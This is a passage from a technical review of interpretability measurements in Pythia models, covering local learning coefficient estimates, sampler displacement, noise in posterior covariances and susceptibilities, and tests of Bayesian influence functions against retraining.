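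Ji and colleagues looked for a better reference than compression. They chose a task with a known algorithm, identified the parts of Pythia-1B that carry it out, and asked whether the same parts could be identified at the same times from the geometry of the loss.

The task is to close nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ). A program can solve it by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and always closing the most recent one. With four types of bracket, Pythia-1B predicts the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

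The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of them to a five-stage circuit by removing and restoring components, tracing which ones read from which, and testing what each one represents. The stages encode the token, update the stack, read the required type of bracket, convert it to a closing bracket, and shape the final prediction. As a check, they erased the 24 dimensions that represent the stack from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random sets of 24 dimensions left it between 58% and 63%.

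They then measured all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints. The circuit was identified without learning coefficients, so it provides the independent evidence that earlier studies at this scale lacked.

### Where the standard sampler goes

Ji and colleagues first ran a large sweep with plain SGLD, without preconditioning, and then examined its draws. They ran two chains for each of five components and the whole model at four checkpoints (24 conditions). They repeated these runs with settings from the devinterp library, γ = 100 and nβ = n/log n, which is 636 for their 5,475 scored positions. They also tried nβ = 1,700.

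They tested whether a chain ended in the region where the model's predictions are nearly unchanged (a divergence of at most 0.02 nats). The table's last column gives the loss on closing brackets, which started at 1.38, for the chain that moved all of the final model's parameters.

| Settings | Median displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending in the region | Loss, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
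| Original sweep: nβ = 1.77, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| γ = 1,000,000, ε = 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the original sweep, the noise in each step was about 100,000 times larger than the contribution of the loss gradient. The chain was therefore close to a random walk, and it raised the whole model's loss to about that of uniform guessing.

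With the library's settings, the loss gradient was much stronger, and the chains fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. The average loss therefore fell below its starting value, which made the LLC estimate negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. At the smaller step size, the median estimates were −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. Dividing by nβ gives a drop in loss of about 0.3 nats in both cases. At the larger step size, the chains for the whole model and for feed-forward blocks diverged.

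The chains in the second row moved typical weights by three times their own size, yet the whole model became better at closing brackets. This result favours the sampler, since large random displacements don't have to ruin a network if the gradient controls the few directions that matter most. But the median divergence from the original predictions was 1.56 nats, so the sampled models behave quite differently from the checkpoint.

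### The displacement calculation

How far should the draws move? In a direction that the loss ignores, they spread with standard deviation 1/√γ, if the chain runs long enough. Ji and colleagues calculate that a γ of about 700,000 limits this spread to 0.05 times the typical size of a weight, which implies a typical size of about 0.024. (In the 24 conditions above, the measured displacements imply weights nearer 0.013, which would make the ratios below almost twice as large.)

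| γ | Spread, 1/√γ | Spread ÷ typical weight size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.19 |
| 700,000 | 0.0012 | 0.05 |

In a billion-parameter model, samples spread along almost every direction as if the loss did not depend on it. An LLC estimate of a few hundred can include full contributions from only about a thousand directions, or slight contributions from a larger number.

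Short chains may not reach the full spread. After T steps of plain SGLD, the variance in an ignored direction is

(1/γ) · (1 − exp(−εγT)).

With γ = 100, ε = 0.00001 and 160 steps, this gives a standard deviation of 0.038, so the chains in the second row of the earlier table would have moved more than twice as far if they had run longer.

Preconditioning replaces ε with εC, where C is different for each weight and is larger when the weight's recent gradients are small. The limit 1/γ doesn't contain C, so preconditioning changes how quickly a weight spreads but not how far it eventually spreads.

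For the compressibility study's run on Pythia-1B (ε = 0.00003, γ = 300, 100 steps), the formula gives a spread of 0.044 if C = 1 and 0.058 if C = 10. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a step size ten times smaller, it gives 0.017 and 0.044. Gradients of single weights in models this large are usually far below 1, so C is probably above 1 for most weights. The draws in Pythia-1B therefore probably moved a typical weight by about twice its own size. Because the spread depends on C, chains in models of different sizes may also have spread to different extents, even though γ and nβ were the same.

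### What a stronger pull leaves

A strong enough pull keeps the draws near the checkpoint, but at γ = 700,000 the loss has almost no influence on them. Ji and colleagues describe this as sampling only the prior.

An average over such draws still contains some information. In the last row of the table of chains, with γ at 1,000,000, the loss rose from 1.38 to 1.41. But by the quadratic formula, an estimate in this range measures only total curvature, not the number of directions.

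The standard used to choose γ = 700,000 is also rather strict. Ji and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one component at a time. All 256 draws preserved the model's predictions in 98% of cases when the noise was 0.05 times the typical weight size, and in 52% of cases when it was 0.2 times. A γ of 50,000, which corresponds to noise of 0.19 times the typical weight size, would therefore often be enough for a single component. A chain that moves the whole model needs a larger γ, because the average damage from the components adds up.

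One could instead keep the strong pull and raise nβ until the loss matters again. Ji and colleagues tried this for seven components at six checkpoints, using a more careful sampler with exact gradients and an accept-or-reject step. They ran four chains on the real loss and four on its quadratic approximation, then compared the results. In 225 of the 630 pairs, at least one set of chains failed the convergence test. The failures were concentrated at nβ of 100,000 and above, where steep directions force the sampler to take small steps, so it moves very slowly in the other directions. Widely spread draws from feed-forward blocks also failed often.

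### Draws from an explicit region

Ji and colleagues therefore stopped relying on a chain to find the right region. For each component, they generate 128 random directions, scaled to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, and move the component both ways along each direction. They keep a draw only if the predictions are preserved at the full displacement, half of it, and a quarter of it. They weight each remaining draw by exp(−τK) to get averages over the localized posterior, where K is the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions and τ corresponds to nβ.

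They also use the Fisher information matrix to compute the quadratic approximation to K for the same draws. If the average of this approximation matches the average of K, the LLC estimate reflects only curvature. Because both averages use the same draws, a difference between them can't come from sampling noise in separate runs.

This weighting is reliable only when τ is small enough that the posterior still resembles plain Gaussian noise. For larger τ, the estimates come from the spectrum calculation described earlier, which probes the Fisher matrix with random vectors instead of sampling weight settings. Across four probes, these estimates had a typical relative spread of 1.4% for the final checkpoint.

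The method measures one component at a time, with 2 million weights in a head and 34 million in a feed-forward block. It doesn't estimate an LLC for the whole model, so it can't simply replace the estimates in the compressibility study.

### Geometry and causal importance

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more for closing brackets. The rank correlation between a component's LLC estimate and the effect of removing it was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.51 among attention heads, and 0.80 among feed-forward blocks.

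The result depends heavily on the inputs. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. But the test is weak evidence of a real difference, because it had only 177 scored positions and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text. When they gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Such a rescaling changes these finite-scale estimates, though it wouldn't change the true learning coefficient.

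As the circuit developed, changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints tended to rise and fall with changes in the effect of removing that component. After correcting both for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the rank correlation between them was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51.

Most of this apparent evidence that geometry follows mechanism reflects a trend that the whole model shares. Pairing each component's curvature with the median removal effect across all components still gives a correlation of 0.50, and pairing it with the removal effect of a random other component gives 0.26. Some information is specific to the component, since its own removal effect gave a better match than other components' effects in 82% of cases, but this is hard to separate from the general trend by looking at one component's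 curve.

Correcting for training time lowers the median correlation over training between the level of curvature and the size of the removal effect from 0.59 to 0.15. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports no such correction for its straight lines.

A simpler measurement tracked the removal effect much more closely. Ji and colleagues scaled each component's output up and down by a fraction of a percent and measured how sharply the predictions changed. Changes in this measurement had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the removal effect. This is not very surprising, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero. But once they included this measurement in the correction, total curvature had almost no remaining association with the removal effect (0.07).

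A component's geometry also depends on the rest of the network. The total curvature of the components rose late in training. To find the source, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints. They attributed essentially all of the rise to the weights in earlier layers, which supply the components' input. The components' own weights would have lowered the curvature slightly. A rising estimate for an attention head therefore doesn't show that the head itself has learned anything.

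At step 32,000, removing any one of the first layer's eight heads had little effect on bracket matching because the others could compensate, but removing all eight had a large effect. The heads' summed curvature followed the sum of their separate removal effects (0.71 for changes) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). Anyone using component-level estimates to look for important mechanisms could therefore miss a redundant group like this.

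### Does the LLC add anything to the Fisher information?

Sampling adds almost nothing to a quadratic approximation in the region where Pythia-1B's predictions are preserved. At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimates ranked the model's components in nearly the same order as total Fisher curvature did, with a rank correlation of 0.997 on synthetic strings. Even at settings where the estimate depends on the number of directions rather than their summed curvature, the contribution from beyond the quadratic approximation was typically 0.03% of the total.

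Counting constrained directions is still useful. The count summarizes the same matrix as the sum of curvatures, but it follows a component's own role more than the shared trend. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own removal effect and 0.13 with the median across components. The count failed mainly for the bracket circuit, whose components became more important along directions the count already included. Singular learning theory motivates the count, but one can compute it from the Fisher spectrum without SGLD.

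In principle, λ can't always be computed from the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues prove that λ equals half the matrix's rank (the number of independent ways the weights affect the predictions) if that rank stays constant near the checkpoint. Where the rank changes, a direction can have zero curvature and still raise the loss as the fourth power of the distance moved. The theory gives good reason to expect some of these directions in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues' measurements don't rule them out, but show that any such directions contribute very little at the scales tested.

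The difference between the estimates and the Fisher prediction grows with distance from the checkpoint. At 0.4 times the typical weight size, estimates for the feed-forward block in the model's third layer exceeded the prediction by 44% at step 2,000. But the draws for such blocks had by then left the region where the model's predictions are preserved. With γ = 300, draws spread about six times further, so the Fisher matrix is unlikely to predict the estimates in the compressibility study. Those estimates may well contain information that the Fisher matrix lacks, but about models that no longer behave like the checkpoint.

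Some of that information may be meaningful. In the original sweep, where weights moved by several times their size, the estimates rose along with the model's internal record of how far back the last open bracket was. The correlation was 0.46 after the usual corrections, and no local measurement showed a comparable relation. But between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the two quantities share a broad trend but don't change at the same time.

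The whole-model estimates from that sweep had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss. A simple explanation is that every draw ends near the same very high loss. The rise in loss is then largest for the checkpoint with the lowest loss, so the estimate mostly repeats the training curve. Assuming a constant loss for the draws accounted for 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates on the two versions of the task. From step 2,000 onwards it accounted for only 18% and 49%, so it can't fully explain the estimates at the later checkpoints that the compressibility study uses.

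### Which published results does the criticism reach?

The negative estimates are probably weak evidence about how estimates behave on ordinary text. Pythia-1B learned to predict text, and at 89% of the scored bracket positions an opening bracket was also legal. A loss that rewards only the observed closing bracket is therefore easy to reduce, and the chains had just 128 strings to fit. The checkpoint is probably much closer to a minimum of its loss on the Pile, where the compressibility study obtained positive values. Those values show that the estimates aren't always negative, though they don't prove that the slope is harmless.

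The divergence at larger step sizes may also be specific to plain SGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSProp preconditioning represented local geometry most faithfully, but Ji and colleagues didn't test it or use the compressibility study's settings. A preconditioned chain might remain stable where theirs diverged, but it would still have the same target distribution and would descend any slope in the loss at least as readily as plain SGLD.

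The displacement problem affects *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. This conclusion doesn't depend on the bracket task, because an estimate in the hundreds at nβ = 30 already implies a rise in loss of several nats. The correlation between the estimates and quantization is still real in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are local learning coefficients or that the sampler stayed near the trained model.

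The small-transformer results depend less on the exact values of the estimates, because Wang and colleagues claimed only that the estimates put heads in the right order, and they checked the resulting groups against what the heads do. Rankings were also more robust than values in the Pythia-1B sweep. Averaging over only the last 60 updates, rather than all of them, typically almost doubled the values but barely changed the order of components (a correlation of 0.994). The loss was still rising in 90% of cases, so a stable order can come from chains that haven't converged, and interpreting it requires outside evidence.

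Ji and colleagues didn't test covariances, so their results don't directly challenge the influence scores in Pythia-2.8B or the susceptibilities in the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Covariances don't subtract a reference loss, so the negative LLC estimates are irrelevant to them. Displacement still matters, because if the sampled models are badly damaged, the covariance describes which losses rise together as a model breaks down. Researchers can check for this without extra computation by reporting the average rise in loss across their draws, in nats, alongside γ and the typical size of the weights.

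## How much sampling noise do posterior covariances carry?

An LLC estimate is a single average over all of a sampler's draws. For susceptibilities and influence scores, researchers estimate thousands or millions of covariances from the same few hundred or thousand draws, and they tend to look at the largest ones. Noise matters more for these covariances because some of a million noisy estimates will be large by chance.

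### The error in a single correlation

Dividing a covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives their correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. If the true correlation is c, an estimate from N independent draws has a standard error of about

(1 − c²)/√N.

When two losses are unrelated, the standard error of their estimated correlation is 1/√N, so 100 independent draws give an error of 0.1. With that many draws, a true correlation of 0.1 is no larger than the error in its estimate.

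Because successive draws from a chain are correlated, N should be an effective number of draws, which is smaller than the actual number. Let a_k be a loss's autocorrelation at lag k, meaning the correlation between its value at one draw and its value k draws later. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which deals with fluid simulations, gives the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

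N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/N) a_k).

For a correlation between two losses, the product of their autocorrelations, a_k b_k, replaces a_k. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces this kind of correction to Bartlett (1935) and Quenouille (1947), and warns that without it the ordinary test overstates significance.

Suppose a chain has 2,000 draws, and each loss has an autocorrelation of 0.95 at lag 1, 0.95² at lag 2 and so on. The chain is then about as informative as 51 independent draws for estimating an average loss, and 102 for estimating the correlation between two unrelated losses. The standard error of that correlation is about 0.1, so an estimate beyond ±0.3 is three standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 0.27% of the time. Among a million unrelated pairs, about 2,700 would have estimated correlations larger than 0.3 in size, and the largest would be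 a little under 0.5. With only 30 effective draws for each correlation, about 100,000 pairs would exceed 0.3, and with 300 probably none would.

The effective number of draws also differs between pairs. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) describes the same problem in networks that link places with correlated weather records, where a record's effective length depends heavily on location. In a neural network, losses that vary along flat directions change most slowly, so using one threshold for the whole matrix produces more false positives among them. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) notes that the ordinary test is valid if either series has no dependence between draws, so the correction matters only when both series change slowly.

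Published settings give a rough idea of the worst case. In the plain update, a weight that doesn't affect the average loss keeps a fraction 1 − εγ/2 of its displacement at each step. Baker and colleagues used ε = 0.001, γ = 300 and four chains of 100 draws for individual tokens. If they recorded every step, their draws are equivalent to about 64 independent ones for losses that vary along these flat directions. *Patterning* uses three times as many draws but a smaller step, so its draws are equivalent to only about 55. Both sets of settings imply an error of roughly 0.13 in a correlation near zero.

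### Too few draws for a large matrix

Sampling produces a table of losses with one row per draw and one column per example. Subtracting each column's mean, multiplying the table's transpose by the table, and dividing by the number of draws gives the covariance matrix. Its rank, the number of independent patterns it contains, can't exceed the number of draws minus one. With four chains of 300 draws, each centred on its own mean, the rank is at most 1,196, even if the matrix covers a million examples.

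The patterns that remain can also look much too strong. For 1,000 unrelated examples, the true correlation matrix has 1,000 patterns, each with a strength (eigenvalue) of 1. The matrix estimated from 100 independent draws has 99 patterns with an average strength of about 10, and the strongest is around 17. Someone who looked only at the estimate might conclude that the examples share a lot of structure.

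This limit rarely affects susceptibilities, because a matrix with one column for each of 32 model components has a rank of at most 32 anyway. It matters more for influence scores between large sets of examples, and for patterning, which inverts a matrix and so amplifies errors in its weakest patterns.

### Drift makes unrelated losses look related

The effective-draws formula assumes that the chain has settled. If two unrelated losses both rise steadily during the recorded part of the chain, they will be correlated only because both rise. The correlation is 0.25 if each loss rises by two standard deviations of its random fluctuations, and 0.57 if each rises by four.

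This kind of drift is likely in local sampling because every chain starts at the trained weights, where the loss is low. Discarding a long enough burn-in removes the resulting correlation, but averaging over chains doesn't, because the losses rise in all of them.

A chain can also wander slowly with no overall trend. As the autocorrelation approaches 1, a whole series carries about as much information as one observation, and *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* points out that a correlation can't be estimated from one observation. For example, the estimated correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, no matter how long they run. Running more chains reduces this noise because each wanders differently, but recording the same stretch of a chain more often does not.

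### Fixed examples and changing mini-batches

If we evaluate a model on the same sentence at every draw, as Kreer and colleagues do for their influence scores, its loss changes only because the weights change. A loss measured on a new mini-batch at each draw also changes because some batches are harder than others.

If the two losses are computed on independent mini-batches, mini-batch noise leaves the estimate of their covariance correct on average but less precise. It also shrinks the estimated correlation. When this noise accounts for half the variance of one loss, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35.

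Baker and colleagues estimate the average loss on random mini-batches and use it twice in their susceptibility formula, once in the observable and once when they subtract it from a token's loss. Using the same batch both times causes a bias, because the shared batch noise counts as covariance and adds its variance to the susceptibility. This bias is the same for every token, so it disappears when they subtract each component's mean across tokens before looking for patterns.

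### A small transformer with known circuits

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. Wang and colleagues had already removed the heads one at a time and worked out what many of them do. Five of the heads form an induction circuit, which predicts that a sequence seen earlier in the text will repeat.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a matrix. The strongest pattern was similar for all heads and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five induction heads from the other 11.

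A pattern this weak could easily be noise, but it also appeared in three more copies of the model trained from different random seeds. If the signs of a layer's eight heads were random, a split chosen in advance would appear only once in 128 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the same result in four models. This is good evidence that the method can find real structure, because the correct answer came from a different method.

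The evidence for individual scores is weaker. The closest thing to a repeat run is a comparison of susceptibilities for whole datasets, estimated from chains of 200 draws, with averages of token scores from separate chains of 100. Across heads and datasets, the two had a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.8, against a theoretical value of 10. But each average covers about 160,000 tokens, so the individual token scores could be much noisier than this agreement suggests. Baker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on ten random samples of tokens and found stable patterns, which shows that they had enough tokens. But all ten samples used the same draws, so this check could not measure noise from the sampler. They acknowledge that successive draws are correlated and that using several chains only partly solves the problem.

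Agreement between heads isn't independent confirmation either, because a head's susceptibility is not a plain sample covariance. Elliott and Murfet explain that the estimator combines a chain that moves only the head's weights with one that moves all the weights. Let φ be the rise in average loss and Δ a token's loss minus the average loss. The estimate can then be rewritten as

−Cov_head(φ, Δ) + mean_head(φ) · [mean_full(Δ) − mean_head(Δ)].

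Every head uses the same value of mean_full(Δ), so an error in the full chain pushes all their scores for that token in the same direction. This shared term may also partly explain why the strongest pattern looks so similar across heads.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M. They computed the susceptibilities of 32 components to 780,000 tokens, which gave each token a vector of 32 numbers. They linked each token to the 45 with the most similar vectors, then searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

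They found 510 clusters. Some contain a single token used in one way. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

Gordon and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws each, with 55 steps between draws. If their preconditioner left the step size unchanged, the 400 draws would be equivalent to about 33 independent draws in a flat direction, and the error in a correlation near zero would be about 0.17. If it made the steps ten times larger, they would be equivalent to about 270, and the error would be about 0.06. They report no repeat sampling run on Pythia-14M.

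As an outside check, they compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and almost all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

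This test is better than relying on human judgement, but it's fairly easy to pass. The autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M and had about 98,000 candidate features. Many clusters also contain only one token, and any feature that detects that token would match. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the match rate. A stricter test would compare that rate with the rate for groups of tokens chosen without a sampler, for example by spelling alone.

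### Why clusters can survive bad estimates

A token's susceptibility to a component is, apart from the shared baseline, a weighted sum of the token's losses across the draws. The weights are the same for every token, so two tokens whose losses rise and fall together get similar susceptibility vectors, whatever distribution the draws come from. Sampling noise shifts both vectors by similar amounts, so the tokens can stay in the same cluster even if every number in their vectors is wrong.

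Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, so that the sampler ignored the loss and added only Gaussian noise to the weights, and still found 288 clusters. Clusters found using the loss were 72% larger on average and contained a wider variety of tokens. Together they covered about 64% of all tokens, compared with 21% for the noise-only clusters. They also separated opening from closing quotation marks, which the noise-only clusters did not. So including the loss adds information, but a method can produce hundreds of clusters without sampling the intended posterior.

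Gordon and colleagues also recomputed the susceptibilities in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster still tended to be close together, while random groups of tokens did not. Each model had its own sampling run, so chance in the original draws can't explain the clusters. When the researchers searched the larger models for new clusters, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that harder sampling may be one reason, along with noisier distances and more overlapping patterns.

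These results are strong evidence that the matrix contains real information about how the model treats different kinds of token. They don't show that any particular entry has the right size or even the right sign. Sorting tokens into broad types may not require accurate entries, but picking the ten training examples that most affect a behaviour does.

### Physical data with a known structure

Hitchcock and colleagues avoid much of this problem by estimating a few averages instead of a large matrix. Their model learns patterns on a 16 × 16 grid, each containing a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. They can calculate exactly which sites must be occupied to complete a path, given the sites the model has already seen.

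They estimated how the loss at these critical sites contributes to the model's susceptibility to the density of occupied sites. The result suggested sparser patterns would make connected paths easier to learn. When they retrained the model, it learned faster on data with more sparse patterns and slower on data with more dense patterns. A simple dot product of gradients gave a similar ordering, though less cleanly, so the experiment is only modest evidence that sampling was necessary.

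A second model, with about 433,000 parameters, predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to collision force changed from positive to negative just as the model's error on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole model showed no such change.

| Study | Chains and draws | Training seeds | Repeat sampling run on the same model |
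|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 4 chains of 200 for datasets, 4 of 100 for tokens | 4 | None reported for individual scores |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-14M | 4 chains of 100 | 1 public model | None reported |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, grid | 12 chains of 512 | None reported | None reported, but standard errors across chains |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, particles | 16 chains of 200 | None reported | None reported, but standard errors across chains |

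Hitchcock and colleagues handle noise more carefully than the other two studies. Each chain has its own random noise and its own fixed evaluation set of 4,096 grid patterns or 2,048 particle states. The spread between chains therefore reflects both sampling noise and the choice of evaluation data, and they don't need to estimate autocorrelations. With 12 chains, the standard error is uncertain by about 20%, compared with 40% for four chains.

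This spread doesn't reflect errors that all the chains share. In the grid experiment, weights with almost no gradient probably spread too slowly to reach their intended range, and their variance within the 512 recorded steps would be only about 0.4% of what the target distribution implies. All 12 chains would therefore miss nearly all the covariance from the flattest directions. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test other sampler settings, and rely on the retraining result as support.

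### Testing individual entries

Researchers can check how noisy the individual entries are, with little extra computation, by computing the matrix separately from each half of their chains and correlating the two versions. Suppose the true correlations between examples have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the full set of draws estimates each one with a standard error of 0.1. The two halves would correlate at only 0.33, and two complete runs at 0.5. None of the three studies reports such a comparison for its individual scores.

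The two halves need different random seeds, because shared random numbers produce shared errors. Even then, high agreement isn't enough to show that an estimate is reliable. Ji and colleagues ranked the components of Pythia-1B by their sampled rise in loss, once on synthetic bracket strings and once on natural text. The two rankings were similar, with a median correlation of 0.89 across 12 checkpoints, even though the components that mattered most differed between the two kinds of text. Rankings by the effect of removing each component had a correlation of only 0.35.

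## Do Bayesian influence scores predict what retraining does?

An influence score predicts how much the trained model's loss on a query would change if a training example counted for more. The most direct test is to change the training data, retrain the model and measure the loss. Kreer and colleagues ran this test on the BIF with two small models. They compared the BIF with several older methods, including EK-FAC, a standard approximation to classical influence functions.

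### Classical influence functions and EK-FAC

The classical calculation treats the trained weights w* as a function of the weight ρ_i on each example. At a minimum, the total gradient Σ_j ρ_j ∇ℓ_j is zero, and it must stay zero when ρ_i changes. Differentiating this condition gives H · dw*/dρ_i + ∇ℓ_i = 0, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. Solving for the shift in the weights and multiplying by the gradient of the observable φ gives

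IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

The formula inverts H because the same push moves the weights far along a direction of low curvature and very little along one of high curvature. Along a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + γI, adding γ to the curvature in every direction.

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces H with the Fisher information matrix and treats each layer separately. It then approximates each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block has 10¹² entries, while the two factors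 have a million each. Inverting the two factors is enough to invert the approximate block. The eigenvalue correction keeps the eigenvectors implied by the factors but re-estimates the eigenvalues from data. These approximations cause errors that more data doesn't remove.

### The BIF as a damped influence function

When the loss is quadratic near w* and β = 1, the localized posterior is a Gaussian centred at w* with covariance Σ = (H + γI)⁻¹. Kreer and colleagues expand φ and ℓ_i in powers of the displacement from w* and take the covariance term by term. The linear parts give g_φᵀ Σ g_i, where g_φ and g_i are the two gradients. Products of a linear and a quadratic part average to zero, because the Gaussian is symmetric. The quadratic parts contribute through the two Hessians, H_φ and H_i. The result is

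BIF(i, φ) = −g_φᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ g_i − ½ tr(H_φ Σ H_i Σ) − higher terms.

The leading term equals the damped classical influence function, with γ as the damping. At other temperatures, the damping relative to the Hessian of the average loss is γ/(nβ).

If no direction is flat, the leading term dominates for large datasets, because H grows with the number of examples and Σ shrinks. Along a flat direction, the spread stays at 1/√γ regardless of dataset size, so only a strong pull keeps the later terms small. Ji and colleagues provide some evidence on how strong the pull must be. Their sampled LLC estimates agreed with the quadratic prediction to within 1.2% at the smallest of three spreads, but differed more at larger spreads. Covariances rely on the same quadratic approximation.

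Under a very strong pull, the BIF reduces to the dot product of the two gradients, which researchers also use as an attribution method called gradient similarity. Gradient similarity is therefore a useful lower benchmark for the BIF, because if the BIF can't beat it, the sampling has added nothing.

### The linear datamodelling score

Retraining a model once for every omitted example would take too long, so researchers leave out many examples at a time. For the linear datamodelling score (LDS), they draw random subsets of the training data, often with half the examples in each, and train a model on each subset. The attribution method predicts a query's loss for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. Its accuracy on that query is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across subsets. The LDS is the average of these correlations over queries, where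 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

Training is random too, and this lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging R retrainings per subset multiplies the underlying correlation by

1/√(1 + λ/R),

where λ here is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly.) They estimate a ratio of 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one retraining per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome would therefore score only about 0.48 on the first and 0.85 on the second.

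Kreer and colleagues print a different formula for the LDS, which ranks the queries within each retrained model and then averages over models. A query's influence scores add up to nearly the same total over each random half of the data, so this version would mostly test whether a method can tell hard queries from easy ones. Their code may well use the standard version, because the LDS values in their language-model test have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.10 for a correlation across 100 models, and 0.06 for one across the 256 queries.

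### An image classifier with 2 million parameters

For their main test, Kreer and colleagues computed influence scores from a ResNet-9 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images as queries. They then trained 100 models from scratch on random subsets of the training images. They varied how many training images they scored and what share of these went into each subset, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

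The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better when the set of scored images was small and slightly worse when the set was large, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both methods beat gradient similarity and TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection. The comparison isn't quite fair to TRAK, which usually averages over several trained models but here had only one.

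The LDS varied a great deal between seeds, but the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity scored similarly within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples. The high noise ratio that Vary and colleagues found for this kind of network supports the first explanation. All the queries share the same 100 training runs, so averaging over even 10,000 queries can't remove the random variation from those runs. But this variation affects all the methods, so differences between them within a seed are more reliable than the scores themselves.

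The retrained models also trained for only one pass through the data, while the model that supplied the scores trained for eight. In the experiments on sampler settings, the smallest subsets contained 475 images and the batch size was 1,024, so one pass allowed at most one gradient step. The BIF's small lead on small datasets may therefore be weak evidence about models trained to convergence.

The two methods also used very different damping. The sampler's settings (nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000) imply a damping of 50 on the average loss, whereas EK-FAC used 10⁻⁸. At a damping of 50, directions with curvature well below 50 all count about equally, as they do in gradient similarity. The BIF still beat gradient similarity, which suggests that directions with higher curvature matter in this network, or that the terms beyond the leading one help.

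Kreer and colleagues swept nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, with and without a 100-step burn-in. Some chains diverged. With the burn-in, the LDS was stable wherever the loss trace had converged, so a user could choose settings for this network by looking at the trace, without retraining.

### A language model with 14 million parameters

The second test started from a checkpoint of Pythia-14M partway through its original training. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned it on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, producing 100 models, and predicted those models' losses on 256 other sequences.

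| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

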